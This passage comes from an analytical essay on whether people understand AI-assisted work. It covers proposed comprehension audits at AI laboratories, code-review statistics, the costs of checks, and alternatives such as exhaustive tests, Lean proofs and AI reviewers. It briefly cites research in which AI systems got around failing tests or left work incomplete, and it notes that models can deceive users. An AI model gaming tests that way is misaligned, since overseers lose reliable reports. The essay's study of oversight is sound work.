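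The team can pass, pass on condition that it fixes some less important gaps by a deadline, or fail. A single critical gap means it fails. The laboratory must then pause the release of every system that depends on the filter, including systems that only its own staff use. Internal use matters because, as Bodkin and colleagues note, recent security incidents at AI companies involved models that had not been released to the public. After repeated failures, the unit responsible would lose its authority to release anything, and the laboratory would have to withdraw the affected releases.

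The team can ask for corrections to the draft report and then appeal to a review board. The board relies mainly on the record of the original meeting, so that appealing doesn't give the team more time to study. The pause continues during the appeal and ends once the auditors confirm that the team has filled the gap.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the grading with two invented audits, which they wrote with the help of an AI model. In one, a team has built a program that runs many training experiments and automatically sends the best-scoring model to other teams. The team leader explains the design well and says that the program ignores any run that stops early. A colleague checks the code and finds that it gives such a run the median scores of the completed runs, so an unfinished model could rank first. Nobody knows whether this has ever happened. The team fails the audit, even though people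 had reviewed every change and the automated tests had passed.

In the other audit, an engineer sees a test score swing by six points, repeats the test, gets a normal result and reports only that one. The engineer can list three possible causes of the swing but can't justify leaving out the first result. Bodkin and colleagues pass the engineer because they consider the mistake poor scientific judgement. This is debatable, since someone who can't say why they excluded a result may not understand the analysis. Another auditor could reasonably have failed the engineer, and that decision determines whether a release stops.

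### What staff would and would not have to explain

The depth of understanding the team needs depends on what the auditors are asking about. The questions in this table are invented.

| How well they must know it | What this covers | A question about the filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deeply | The design, how the software behaves, and why the team made its main decisions | What happens to a document whose language the filter can't identify? |
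| Fairly well | The main findings and the analysis of the results | Which test scores changed, and did any experiment behave strangely? |
| No better than the field as a whole | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour | Why did the model get better at chemistry and worse at poetry? |

Deep understanding of the software includes knowing its unusual cases, its likely failures, and any difference between what the team asked the agents for and what they produced. The team also has to know how it obtained its results and which anomalies appeared. The team can pass even if its scientific conclusions turn out to be wrong.

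Nobody knows the answer to the question about chemistry and poetry, because developers don't design a model's specific behaviours. "You're sort of growing it," Alex Mallen, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). If auditors required an answer, every team would fail, even those that knew their work thoroughly.

This exemption makes the audits feasible but leaves out some of the most serious risks. The three people could explain every line of the filter and still train a model that deceives its users. Bodkin and colleagues accept this, and present the audits as a way to give early warning and slow work down rather than to make the model safe.

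### How many audits would be enough?

Auditors could examine only a small part of a large laboratory's work, so they need to know how many audits would probably reveal a problem. If a share *f* of contributions would fail an audit, a randomly chosen contribution has a probability of 1 − *f* of passing. The probability that *n* randomly chosen contributions all pass is (1 − *f*)ⁿ, so the probability of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

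If *d* is the chance of detection that the auditors want, they need

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ ≥ *d*, which means (1 − *f*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − *d*.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) ≤ ln(1 − *d*). Since ln(1 − *f*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality. The smallest number of audits is therefore

*n* = ln(1 − *d*) / ln(1 − *f*), rounded up.

If 10% of contributions would fail and the auditors want a 90% chance of finding at least one, they need ln(0.1) / ln(0.9) = 21.9, or 22 audits.

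This assumes that the auditors recognise every failure. If they recognise only 60%, each audit has a 0.6 × 10%, or 6%, chance of revealing one. The calculation becomes ln(0.1) / ln(0.94) = 37.2, so they need 38 audits. The first three columns of numbers below match those of Bodkin and colleagues, and the last uses the 60% assumption.

| Share of work that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance | Audits for a 90% chance if auditors miss 40% of failures |
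| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 | 76 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 | 38 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 | 15 |

Seventeen audits a quarter, which Bodkin and colleagues consider modest, would be enough to find widespread ignorance, but showing that a laboratory had no problem would take far more. Even if 22 randomly chosen teams all passed and the auditors never missed a failure, the laboratory's staff could still be unable to explain almost 10% of its work. And at a laboratory with 1,000 contributions a quarter, any one dangerous change would have only about a 2% chance of being examined in 22 random audits. The auditors would therefore also look for signs of trouble.

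The formula doesn't account for auditors wrongly failing a team, which matters because each failure stops work. If auditors wrongly fail 5% of teams that understand what they did, a laboratory where every team understands its work would still have a 68% chance of at least one failure in 22 audits. The appeal therefore has to correct mistakes reliably, and a laboratory shouldn't conclude much from a single failure.

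Rare audits might still change how everyone works. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. That experiment took place long before anyone supervised AI agents, and its participants may have felt more accountable than a researcher who expects an audit once every few years.

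### What open-source projects show

Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs that people are paying less attention to AI research code. They studied 2,135 public AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, at least 17% of proposed changes carried traces of AI, such as a label that a coding agent adds automatically. The true share is probably higher because many people use AI without leaving a trace. The typical regular contributor was submitting 183% more code than in early 2024.

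The table shows how often someone other than the author formally reviewed a change that went into a project, and how many comments reviewers left on the code. The bulk accounts are the 42 that had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter. They may or may not use AI.

| Type of change | Reviewed, early 2024 | Reviewed, June 2026 | Comments per 1,000 lines, early 2024 | Comments per 1,000 lines, June 2026 |
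| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No sign of AI | 77–78% | 79% | 3.96 | 1.82 |
| Signs of AI | None found | 71% | None found | 1.44 |
| From bulk accounts | 44–55% | 20% | 1.4–2.2 | 0.8 |

People still review most ordinary changes. The gap in review between changes with and without signs of AI disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors instead of their number of changes, so a few busy projects may account for it. The fall in review for bulk accounts is also smaller than it looks, since people reviewed 44% of these accounts' changes in June 2026 in projects that were active throughout the study.

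The number of comments per line fell by more than half, partly because the changes got bigger. The study's totals imply that the average reviewed change with no sign of AI grew from about 370 lines to about 600, while comments per change fell by roughly a quarter, from about 1.4 to 1.1. Changes with signs of AI also received about 1.1 comments each. Fewer comments on larger changes probably mean that reviewers were reading each line less closely.

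It doesn't prove that they understood less. The line counts include software-generated files that nobody needs to read, and reviewers have less to say about code with fewer small mistakes. A reviewer may follow every step without commenting, or leave ten comments about variable names. The comments also come from reviewers, whereas the auditors would mainly question the people who directed the work. Companies may review their private code quite differently from these public projects.

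A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for software engineers, suggests that people can review code without fully understanding it. Inc. Russia reports that 82% of the 377 respondents said staff checked most or all AI-written code by hand. Only 26% were confident that they understood it as well as code written by a person, and 58% said they understood only the general idea. The respondents worked in software across the United States and Europe, not specifically in AI laboratories. A laboratory could therefore truthfully report that people review all its code and still fail many comprehension audits.

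Bodkin and colleagues use these measures only to decide where auditors should look. They suggest that laboratories also analyse records of staff working with agents, to see how precisely people specify the work, how often they question the agent and how long they spend inspecting its output. No leading laboratory has published such figures as evidence of what its staff understand.

### How a laboratory could defeat the audits

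A team that gets three days' notice could use the time to study the filter with an AI agent. Bodkin and colleagues hope to prevent this with short notice, unexpected follow-up questions and a search for records showing what the team knew at the time. They would also protect individuals from punishment, so that people have less reason to hide what they don't know. But the team's release still depends on the result, so anyone who admits to having learned an answer the night before makes a failure more likely, and colleagues waiting to release the model would resent that.

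Records can also mislead, because an agent can write a convincing account of decisions that nobody considered. Cramming does mean that somebody finally understands the filter, but it hides the wider loss of understanding that the audits are meant to detect. The team may have approved other work without understanding it.

The auditors might also avoid failing anyone. They could depend on the laboratory for income or access to its models, and after months in its offices they might come to see its problems as its staff do. Bodkin and colleagues propose rotating auditors, having a separate board oversee them and banning conflicts of interest. In the strongest version of their plan, a regulator requires the audits and the laboratory cannot choose its auditors. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that few organisations have the necessary expertise and that these have only a handful of possible clients.

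METR's review of Anthropic shows another limit on independence. METR reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove confidential information before publication. According to Diario Popular, METR said the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so readers had to trust METR's judgement more than usual. In a statement published by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up. That concern is reasonable and would apply equally to a detailed report on how a laboratory trains its models. The public might therefore learn that a team had passed a test of its understanding but be unable to judge whether the questions were hard.

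Competition could be harder to overcome, because it gives the whole laboratory a reason to weaken the audits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as a claim that the company will lose to its rivals unless each model helps to build the next. He also concludes that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. A company in that position would be reluctant to hold back a model just because three people couldn't explain a filter.

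Bodkin and colleagues reply that laboratories have their own reasons to fear losing control of their research, and that publishing results would make it harder to quietly weaken the audits. They also point out that OpenAI and Anthropic promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Neither promise covers testing what staff understand. More importantly, the laboratory's own leaders would enforce the pause, and the auditors would only monitor whether they did. Without a law or a binding contract, auditors could report that the leaders had ignored a failure, but couldn't stop the release. Bodkin and colleagues ultimately want governments to make the audits compulsory.

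A laboratory could also hide some work from the auditors. Bodkin and colleagues think this would be difficult for major projects, because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power and laboratories track who uses it. This argument is convincing for a full training run, but less so for a small experiment or a short change to a safety filter, which may need little computing power.

Work might also escape the proposed rules without anyone hiding it, if no person had really directed it. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, described a stage at which AI starts most of the agents and people look only at exceptions. In July 2026 he wrote that Anthropic was one step short of this stage and moving towards it. The rules would still require whoever accepted the results to explain them. A manager with a thousand agents probably couldn't, and the laboratory would have to change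 how it worked or find someone who could. Bodkin and colleagues don't accept review by another AI system as a replacement for human understanding.

### What a pilot could find out

Nobody had tried comprehension audits when Bodkin and colleagues published their proposal. By early December 2026, no laboratory appeared to have adopted the audits or announced a pilot, and nobody appeared to have published a detailed criticism.

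Bodkin and colleagues propose starting with a trial of 22 audits over three months, carried out by two full-time outside auditors. The laboratory would respond to the findings but not have to pause any work. The trial would track how many gaps the auditors found, whether preparation and scheduling stayed within the agreed limits, and whether measures such as review comments predicted poor understanding. Each auditor would grade every team independently before the two compared notes, and they should agree on at least 90% of their topic ratings.

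That level of agreement would be less impressive if almost everyone passed. Two auditors who each passed a random 95% of topics would agree roughly 90% of the time. The pilot should therefore report how often its auditors agree on failures.

Bodkin and colleagues also concede that if the auditors found few gaps, the pilot couldn't show whether the staff understood their work or the auditors were bad at spotting gaps. A laboratory could settle this by including some people known not to understand the work. It could give volunteers from another team three days and an AI agent to prepare, then have them answer the auditors' questions about a filter they had never worked on. If the auditors passed most of these volunteers, they would probably pass a real team that had prepared the same way.

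## What would the requirement cost, and who would bear it?

Every check of understanding takes somebody's working time, and the people who review AI-written work already have too little. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of code changes they completed each month. This took ten months. In April 2026, the average active developer submitted 44 changes, up from 21 a month in early 2025.

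The total number of changes tripled, because more people were also submitting code, but the number of reviewers grew by only half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers covered 84% of changes by the end. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but silently approved about twice as many as before.

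A 20-minute check on each of 44 changes a month would take almost 15 hours, or about two working days. A developer who lost that time would still complete about 40 changes, nearly twice as many as before. The bigger problem is finding someone to ask the questions. If reviewers had to ask them, they would lose two days a month for every developer they examined.

The study also gives sceptics some support. The company did not reverse a larger share of its changes as human review declined, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures would miss most security incidents and code that will be hard to maintain in three years. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools and had a lot of new code, where the gains were largest, so other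 companies may see a smaller increase in output. He and colleagues say it remains an open question "how much a human must understand before code ships".

The best reply to the objection about time is that reviewers already lose time when authors don't understand their changes. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 34% of developers said that at least half the time, they spent extra effort working out changes that the author had explained badly. Almost half said authors were now more often unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said this happened less often. One interviewee described asking an author about a decision and being told, "AI just did this and I left it like that". Developers rated moving work from reviewers back to authors among the most helpful remedies, and checking the author's understanding would do this. Nobody has measured how much of the reviewers' time it would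 save.

### When a check pays for itself

Let *C* be the cost of a check and *L* the cost of a serious failure. If the check lowers the chance of a failure from *p*₀ to *p*₁, it prevents an average loss of (*p*₀ − *p*₁)*L*. It pays for itself when that is more than *C*, which means

*L* > *C* / (*p*₀ − *p*₁).

A 20-minute check of someone who earns $90 an hour costs $30. If the check cuts the chance of a serious failure from 1% to 0.6%, it saves money when a failure would cost more than $30 / 0.004, or $7,500. These numbers are invented, and small changes to them change the result a lot.

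| What differs from the example | A failure must cost more than |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | $7,500 |
| A colleague on the same pay asks the questions | $15,000 |
| One check in ten wrongly stops a change worth $500 | $20,000 |
| The check cuts the risk only from 1% to 0.9% | $30,000 |
| Failures are ten times rarer (0.1%, cut to 0.06%) | $75,000 |

Mistakes range from a misplaced button, which would cost less than the smallest of these amounts, to a leak of psychiatric notes across a whole hospital, which could easily cost more than the largest.

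The employer knows the hourly pay, but nobody has measured most of the other inputs. There is no good estimate of how often an AI-assisted change causes a serious failure, or of how long it takes to check a professional's understanding of a real change. The most important unknown is how much such a check reduces the risk. The Explanation Gate experiment found that people who faced such a check were better at repairing faults, but it gave no evidence that they let fewer faults through.

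The check could also pay for itself by helping the engineer repair failures and contain the damage. If the chance of failure stayed at 1%, better repairs would have to save more than $3,000 per failure.

The hospital pays for the engineer's time, but much of the harm from a leak falls on patients. A manager who counts only the hospital's losses might reject a check that is worthwhile when patients' losses are included. This is a reason for regulators to require checks on the most sensitive work instead of leaving the decision to employers.

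### Who gets shut out

Occupational licensing also requires people to qualify before they may do a job. Peter Blair and Bobby Chung (2019) compared occupations that some American states license and others don't, and estimated that licensing reduces the number of people working in them by 17% to 27%. In research reviewed by a 2015 White House report, stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in 9 of 11 studies, but with better quality in only 2 of 12.

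Tests can have the same effect without the rest of a licensing system. Joshua Angrist and Jonathan Guryan (2008) found that teachers' pay went up when American states required new teachers to pass a test, but they found no sign that the teachers were better qualified. The test may have discouraged good candidates who had other options.

Licensing has sometimes saved lives. D. Mark Anderson and colleagues (2020) estimated that requiring American midwives to have a licence in the early twentieth century reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. Many midwives then had little formal training, and mistakes were often fatal, so licensing could improve care a lot. Many other studies rely on customer ratings and school test scores, which would not reflect a rare disaster.

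Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023) estimated that workers bear about 70% of the net loss from licensing, and consumers 30%, in occupations that only some states license. Higher pay made up for only part of what workers spent on the required training.

These findings apply more to understanding requirements that resemble licences. Most licences take months or years to earn, whereas explaining one change to a colleague takes minutes and would put off far fewer people. An exam that scientists had to pass before an AI system would help them with virology would be much more like a licence. The people who set such an exam might also benefit from keeping others out. North Carolina's dental board, which practising dentists controlled, ordered people who weren't dentists to stop whitening teeth, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled that the board was not automatically exempt from competition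 law. Senior engineers who decide who may use an AI agent could have a similar conflict of interest.

People who use AI to do work they couldn't do before have the most to lose from the requirement. He and colleagues found that managers' output at one company rose by about 86% when they started using AI, compared with 27% to 42% for most engineers. They suggest that AI let managers who had written little code contribute more. Some of these managers would probably struggle to explain what they submitted, although the study didn't test this.

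A strict rule could harm the people an organisation serves. For example, the manager of a small clinic, who can't program, might have an AI agent write a tool that finds patients who have missed a blood test. The rule would stop her from using the tool because she can't explain how it searches the records. The clinic can't afford a programmer, so some patients would go without a reminder. The clinic would have to investigate if the tool leaked patient records, but nobody would investigate a reminder that was never sent. An organisation that counts only the failures it prevents will therefore make its checks too strict.

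Free retakes would help the manager a little. They remove the fee but not the hours of study, and each extra attempt makes it more likely that someone passes without understanding the work. AI tutoring could help more because it shortens the study. The manager could spend an evening asking the agent how the search works and what happens when a patient has two records, then explain it to someone at another clinic. But nobody has tested whether people who prepare this way are later as good at catching faults as people who learned by doing the work.

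### Who gets the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how the person nearest to an automated system can take the blame when it fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed it, much as the crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and the crew never regained control. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had started to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

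Elish also points out that an autopilot counts as working correctly under certification rules if it gives the pilot a set amount of time to take over. By that standard the autopilot on Flight 447 had not failed, and no certificate covered its handover to the crew, so the crew was the only part of the system that could have failed.

In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona. The car's software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car was off while Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She was partly to blame, since investigators had found that she was looking at her phone.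 This is consistent with Elish's argument that attention to operators' mistakes hides other people's.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies her idea to a nurse whose job is to check a medical chatbot. When the chatbot recommends a drug the patient shouldn't take, people blame the nurse for missing it.

Experiments suggest that some of the blame for harm involving AI tends to shift to the people who use it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where AI had contributed to harm, such as lost data. At first, 36% of them put some of the blame on the AI system. All the participants then divided the blame again after being told that an AI system can't be legally at fault. In 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of that blame moved to the user or even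 the victim, rather than all of it going to the company that supplied the AI.

In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), people held a worker more responsible for a team's error when the worker's partner was an AI than when it was another person, even when that meant blaming themselves. Taking away someone's choices may not shift responsibility to the developer either. In *Don't blame me* (2026), 274 people supervised a simulated drone, and an AI system limited some of them to a single action. Those people assigned no more responsibility to the AI and its developer than people who could choose between six actions did.

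None of these experiments certified anyone's understanding, so we can only reason about how a certificate would affect blame. A test could protect the hospital engineer before anything goes wrong, because failing it would give the engineer a documented reason to refuse to approve the agent's change. That is easier to defend to a manager than a vague unease. After a leak, a pass could help show that the engineer took reasonable care.

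But passing also removes the engineer's best excuse. The hospital's lawyer could point out that the engineer had certified that they understood the permission system, without mentioning that they had forty changes to approve that day. If the agent had also met its supplier's standards, the engineer would be in much the same position as the Air France pilots. An American employer usually has to pay for harm its staff cause by being careless at work, so the engineer would mainly risk their job and reputation. A freelance programmer could face the claim personally.

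Bodkin and colleagues reply that their comprehension audits would avoid this problem because AI researchers, unlike the operators Elish describes, are supposed to understand and control what they build. The audits would also hold the whole team responsible and forbid punishing individuals. This reply is persuasive as long as researchers control how much work they accept. If their managers set a pace that makes understanding impossible, the whole team, instead of one person, takes the blame for something it couldn't control.

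A certificate that describes only the engineer's knowledge probably exposes them more than it protects them. It would be fairer if the hospital also had to sign it, stating how much time the engineer has for each change and confirming that they may stop a release. Lin and colleagues would also require developers and employers to disclose anything about a system's design or use that is likely to weaken people's oversight of it. After a leak, investigators could then see whether the engineer had ignored a problem or never had time to look for one.

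### Box-ticking

People can comply with a check without thinking about their work. Lin and colleagues list six ways this can happen and suggest a remedy for each. The hospital examples in this table are invented.

| Problem | In the hospital | Proposed remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ritual | Engineers give the same answer about ward rules for every change | Ask about the particular change, and don't ask every time |
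| Too much friction | Staff skip the check or stop using the approved agent | Ask only when work is new, uncertain or high-stakes |
| Explanation theatre | The agent's persuasive summary stops the engineer from looking further | Show the assumptions, the missing evidence and the cases where the change would fail |
| Wrong incentives | Managers praise whoever releases the most changes | Reward people for investigating and for raising concerns |
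| Misleading signals | Confident wording or a green tick makes people stop checking too soon | Show how uncertain the result is, and prompt people to check when it looks overconfident |
| One size fits all | An expert and a new recruit get identical questions | Match the questions to the person and adjust them as they learn |

Incentives are the hardest of these problems to fix by redesigning the software. Lin and colleagues argue that giving empty answers is a rational response when an organisation rewards speed and penalises delay. One of Newman's interviewees mentioned needing "to merge 3 PRs a week" (pull requests, or proposed code changes) and thought such numbers might count for more in performance reviews. Another said that leaders see how fast AI writes code but don't allow for the time needed to review it. The company with the doubling target measured success by the number of completed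 changes, which didn't show that reviewers were commenting on a much smaller share of them.

A strict rule would put these organisations under immediate pressure to bend it. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports a 2026 survey in which 81% of teams said they had merged AI-written code they didn't fully understand. TestMu AI, which ran the survey, sells software testing, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Even if the true figure were half that, many teams would have to slow down, change how they work or pretend to understand the code.

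Lin and colleagues have not tested their remedies, and some would create new ways to cheat. If engineers face questions only about high-stakes changes, someone has to decide which changes count as high-stakes, and a team in a hurry will call its work routine. If managers reward time spent investigating, people can leave a file open without reading it. He and colleagues suggest that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside any target for output, and decide in advance which changes can go out without human review. This at least makes it harder for a company to stop reviewing changes without anyone deciding to.

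### Moving to tools without checks

People can also avoid the check altogether. An engineer who finds the hospital's approved agent tiresome could paste the permission code into a chatbot on their own phone. The hospital would then have no record of what the chatbot wrote, and its code might be on another company's servers.

If enough people do this, the requirement raises the average risk, even if the check helps everyone who takes it. In the earlier example, the check cut the chance of a serious failure from 1% to 0.6%. Suppose the chance rises to 2% for work that staff move to unapproved tools, and that they move a share *s* of all their work. The average risk is then 0.6% × (1 − *s*) + 2% × *s*, which is lower than the original 1% only if *s* is below about 29%. Nobody has measured how much work would move.

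The hospital can prevent most of this by putting the check where code enters the live system, so it applies whichever tool wrote the code. Ghostty's maintainers similarly expect contributors to explain their changes without AI's help. Staff could still use an unapproved chatbot, but they would gain much less from it.

An AI company that wants to keep dangerous help from attackers can't fully control where its answers end up. Its exam or verified-access programme applies only to its own customers. Someone who fails can try a less careful company, or an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone can run it on their own computer. The developer can't make users take an exam, and users can often remove the model's safeguards by training it a little further.

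Bodkin and colleagues accept that their audits don't cover research with open-weight models. They consider the large laboratories a more urgent danger, because AI research with serious consequences needs the best models, huge computing power and a lot of data. That reasoning doesn't apply to someone who only wants instructions for an attack, since a single capable model might be enough. An exam for access to a restricted model can keep dangerous help from attackers only while that model is much more helpful than any they can get freely. Once an open-weight model catches up, attackers could use it to avoid an exam that honest researchers would still have to take.

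## Can other checks replace human understanding?

An organisation could avoid most of these drawbacks if it could make AI-assisted work safe without anyone understanding the work. People already rely on many things they couldn't explain. Patients take medicines and passengers board aircraft without knowing how they work, and engineers use theorems without having read the proofs. This is mostly safe because somebody tested the medicine, inspected the aircraft or checked the proof. Perhaps the hospital should spend its money on checking the permission code rather than on questioning the engineer about it.

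### Depending on experts

The philosopher John Hardwig defended this kind of reliance in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He argued that someone with good reasons to think an expert has good reasons for a belief also has good reasons to hold it, even if they could never follow the expert's evidence. He also argued that people who insisted on working everything out for themselves would often end up with worse beliefs.

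Experts depend on one another in the same way. One of Hardwig's examples was a particle physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or fully checked the whole experiment. He concluded that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

But in that experiment, someone understood each part. A physicist who relied on a colleague's measurement could ask the colleague to defend it. In the hospital, the doctor trusts the engineer and the engineer trusts the AI agent, but there may be nobody beyond the agent to ask. If so, Hardwig's argument gives the doctor no reason to trust the code, unless the agent's track record can replace an expert's reasons.

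In medicine, a track record can sometimes replace understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and researchers still disagree about how general anaesthetics make people unconscious. But doctors knew how a given dose usually affected different patients. Tablets also have the same ingredients every time, whereas an AI agent writes a different change each time and its supplier may replace the model next month. The agent's past successes are therefore weaker evidence about its next change.

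The hospital could use four kinds of check alongside the engineer's understanding, or instead of it.

| Check | What it guarantees | What a person must still understand | How it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated tests | The work gives the expected results in the cases they cover | Which results are right and which cases matter | Nobody thought of the case that goes wrong |
| Machine-checked proof | A formal statement follows from its assumptions | Whether the statement says what people meant | The proof is valid but proves something else |
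| Review by another AI | Nothing, though it may find faults | What the reviewer tends to miss | It makes the same mistake as the AI that did the work |
| Limits that make actions reversible | People can restore the earlier state | Which effects nobody can undo | The harm spreads before anyone notices |

### Testing every case

The hospital's original tests missed the psychiatric notes because they covered only a pharmacist and a receptionist opening a medication chart. A computer could test every combination of staff role, employee's ward, patient's ward and record type. If the hospital has 20 roles, 40 wards and 12 record types, that is 20 × 40 × 40 × 12 = 384,000 combinations. The hospital could test them all before and after the agent's change and list every permission that differs.

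The change should let pharmacists open medication charts on their own ward, so the list should have 40 entries, one for each ward. If the list also includes psychiatric notes, the engineer will see the fault without reading any code, but they need to know who in the hospital should see which records.

This works because the permission system has a limited number of cases and a clear right answer for each. It would still miss the pharmacist whose ward field is blank, unless somebody remembered to include "no ward" as a case. The hospital should also keep the comparison where the agent can't edit it. Bodkin and colleagues cite research in which AI systems left work incomplete or got around tests they were failing.

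### What a machine-checked proof proves

Mathematicians can prove that a claim holds in every case instead of only testing some cases. In a machine-checked proof, a person or an AI system writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program checks that every step follows.

Human checking had already reached its limits in some parts of mathematics. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* describes Tom Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the most efficient way to pack spheres. The proof included hundreds of pages of text and extensive computer calculations. After years of review, the journal's referees couldn't certify all of it, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it.

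AI has made the problem much bigger. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). An unreleased model produced most of the new work. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, and most of the published results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

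OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because a sign error broke an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

None of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with a proof in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, though more than 40% of the release came with Lean code. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quotes Scientific American's view that the results verified in Lean are "all but certain to be correct". But Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians learning the language, explains that people need to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it, and that by mid-November nobody had done this systematically for OpenAI's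 release.

Some problems are technical. An author can use the keyword "sorry", which makes Lean accept a step without proof, or add a convenient assumption, but both are easy to search for. Lean itself recently had a soundness bug, a fault that can let a checker accept a false proof. Running the proof through a second, independently written checker reduces that risk.

It is harder to make sure that the formal statement says what people meant. Suppose the hospital wants a proof that its new code protects the psychiatric notes, and the agent proves this statement:

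For every person *p* and every note *n*, if *p* has the role "pharmacist" and *n* is psychiatric, then *p* cannot open *n*.

This statement looks right, but if the role is named "pharmacy staff" in the hospital's software, it is true whatever the code does, because nobody has the role "pharmacist". Lean would correctly accept the proof even if every pharmacist could read the notes. To catch this, someone has to know the role's name in the software.

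OpenAI's release contains simpler mismatches. theHigherGeometer (2026), an account on the social network Mathstodon, quotes the Xena Project's estimate that for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript offers a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which has been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered more, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could easily have assumed it did.

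Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found a different mismatch in a result about the equations of fluid motion that OpenAI announced in September. The proof that Lean checked was not the one in the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. If they are right, the theorem is safe to use. But anyone who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true is studying an argument that Lean hasn't checked.

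Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could faithfully translate every mathematical text into a formal language, because ordinary mathematical writing is ambiguous. Even if that is true of all texts taken together, a person can still compare one theorem with its translation.

Sometimes the comparison is easy. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 199-page manuscript about the Riemann zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how prime numbers are spaced. The manuscript presents a proof that the function is never zero when the real part of its input is above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's shared library, so a trick would be hard to hide. Somebody outside OpenAI has also repeated the check. A mathematician who reads the nine lines and knows the definition has good reason to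 believe the theorem without reading the 199 pages.

Mathematicians want much more from a proof than the knowledge that a theorem is true. In a lecture reported by The Indian Express, Fields medallist Terence Tao argued that solving problems is only a means to broader ends. In ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of OpenAI's papers so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have binned it. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts "AI garbage", according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The hospital also needs more than correctness. A proof that the permission code is safe today would not help the engineer change it next month, although the agent could try to prove the new version safe too.

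Without a machine-checked proof, mathematicians must rely on experts, who may not have finished checking the result. On 26 October, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, has a sound basis. Hindustan Times reports that the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee has said that it would first "like to be convinced that it is correct". Until the committee is convinced, it can't give outsiders reasons to believe the result.

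Proofs are rare outside mathematics because few organisations can state exactly what they want. The hospital probably could state this exactly, since a permission is either right or wrong. The AI laboratory whose agents rewrote the filter for training documents could prove that the filter removes every document on a list, but not that it keeps the documents that make a model honest.

### Asking a second AI

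An AI reviewer needs no formal statement and can look at any kind of work. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI already reviewed more changes than people did. Companies publish much more about how many changes AI reviewers read than about how many faults they miss.

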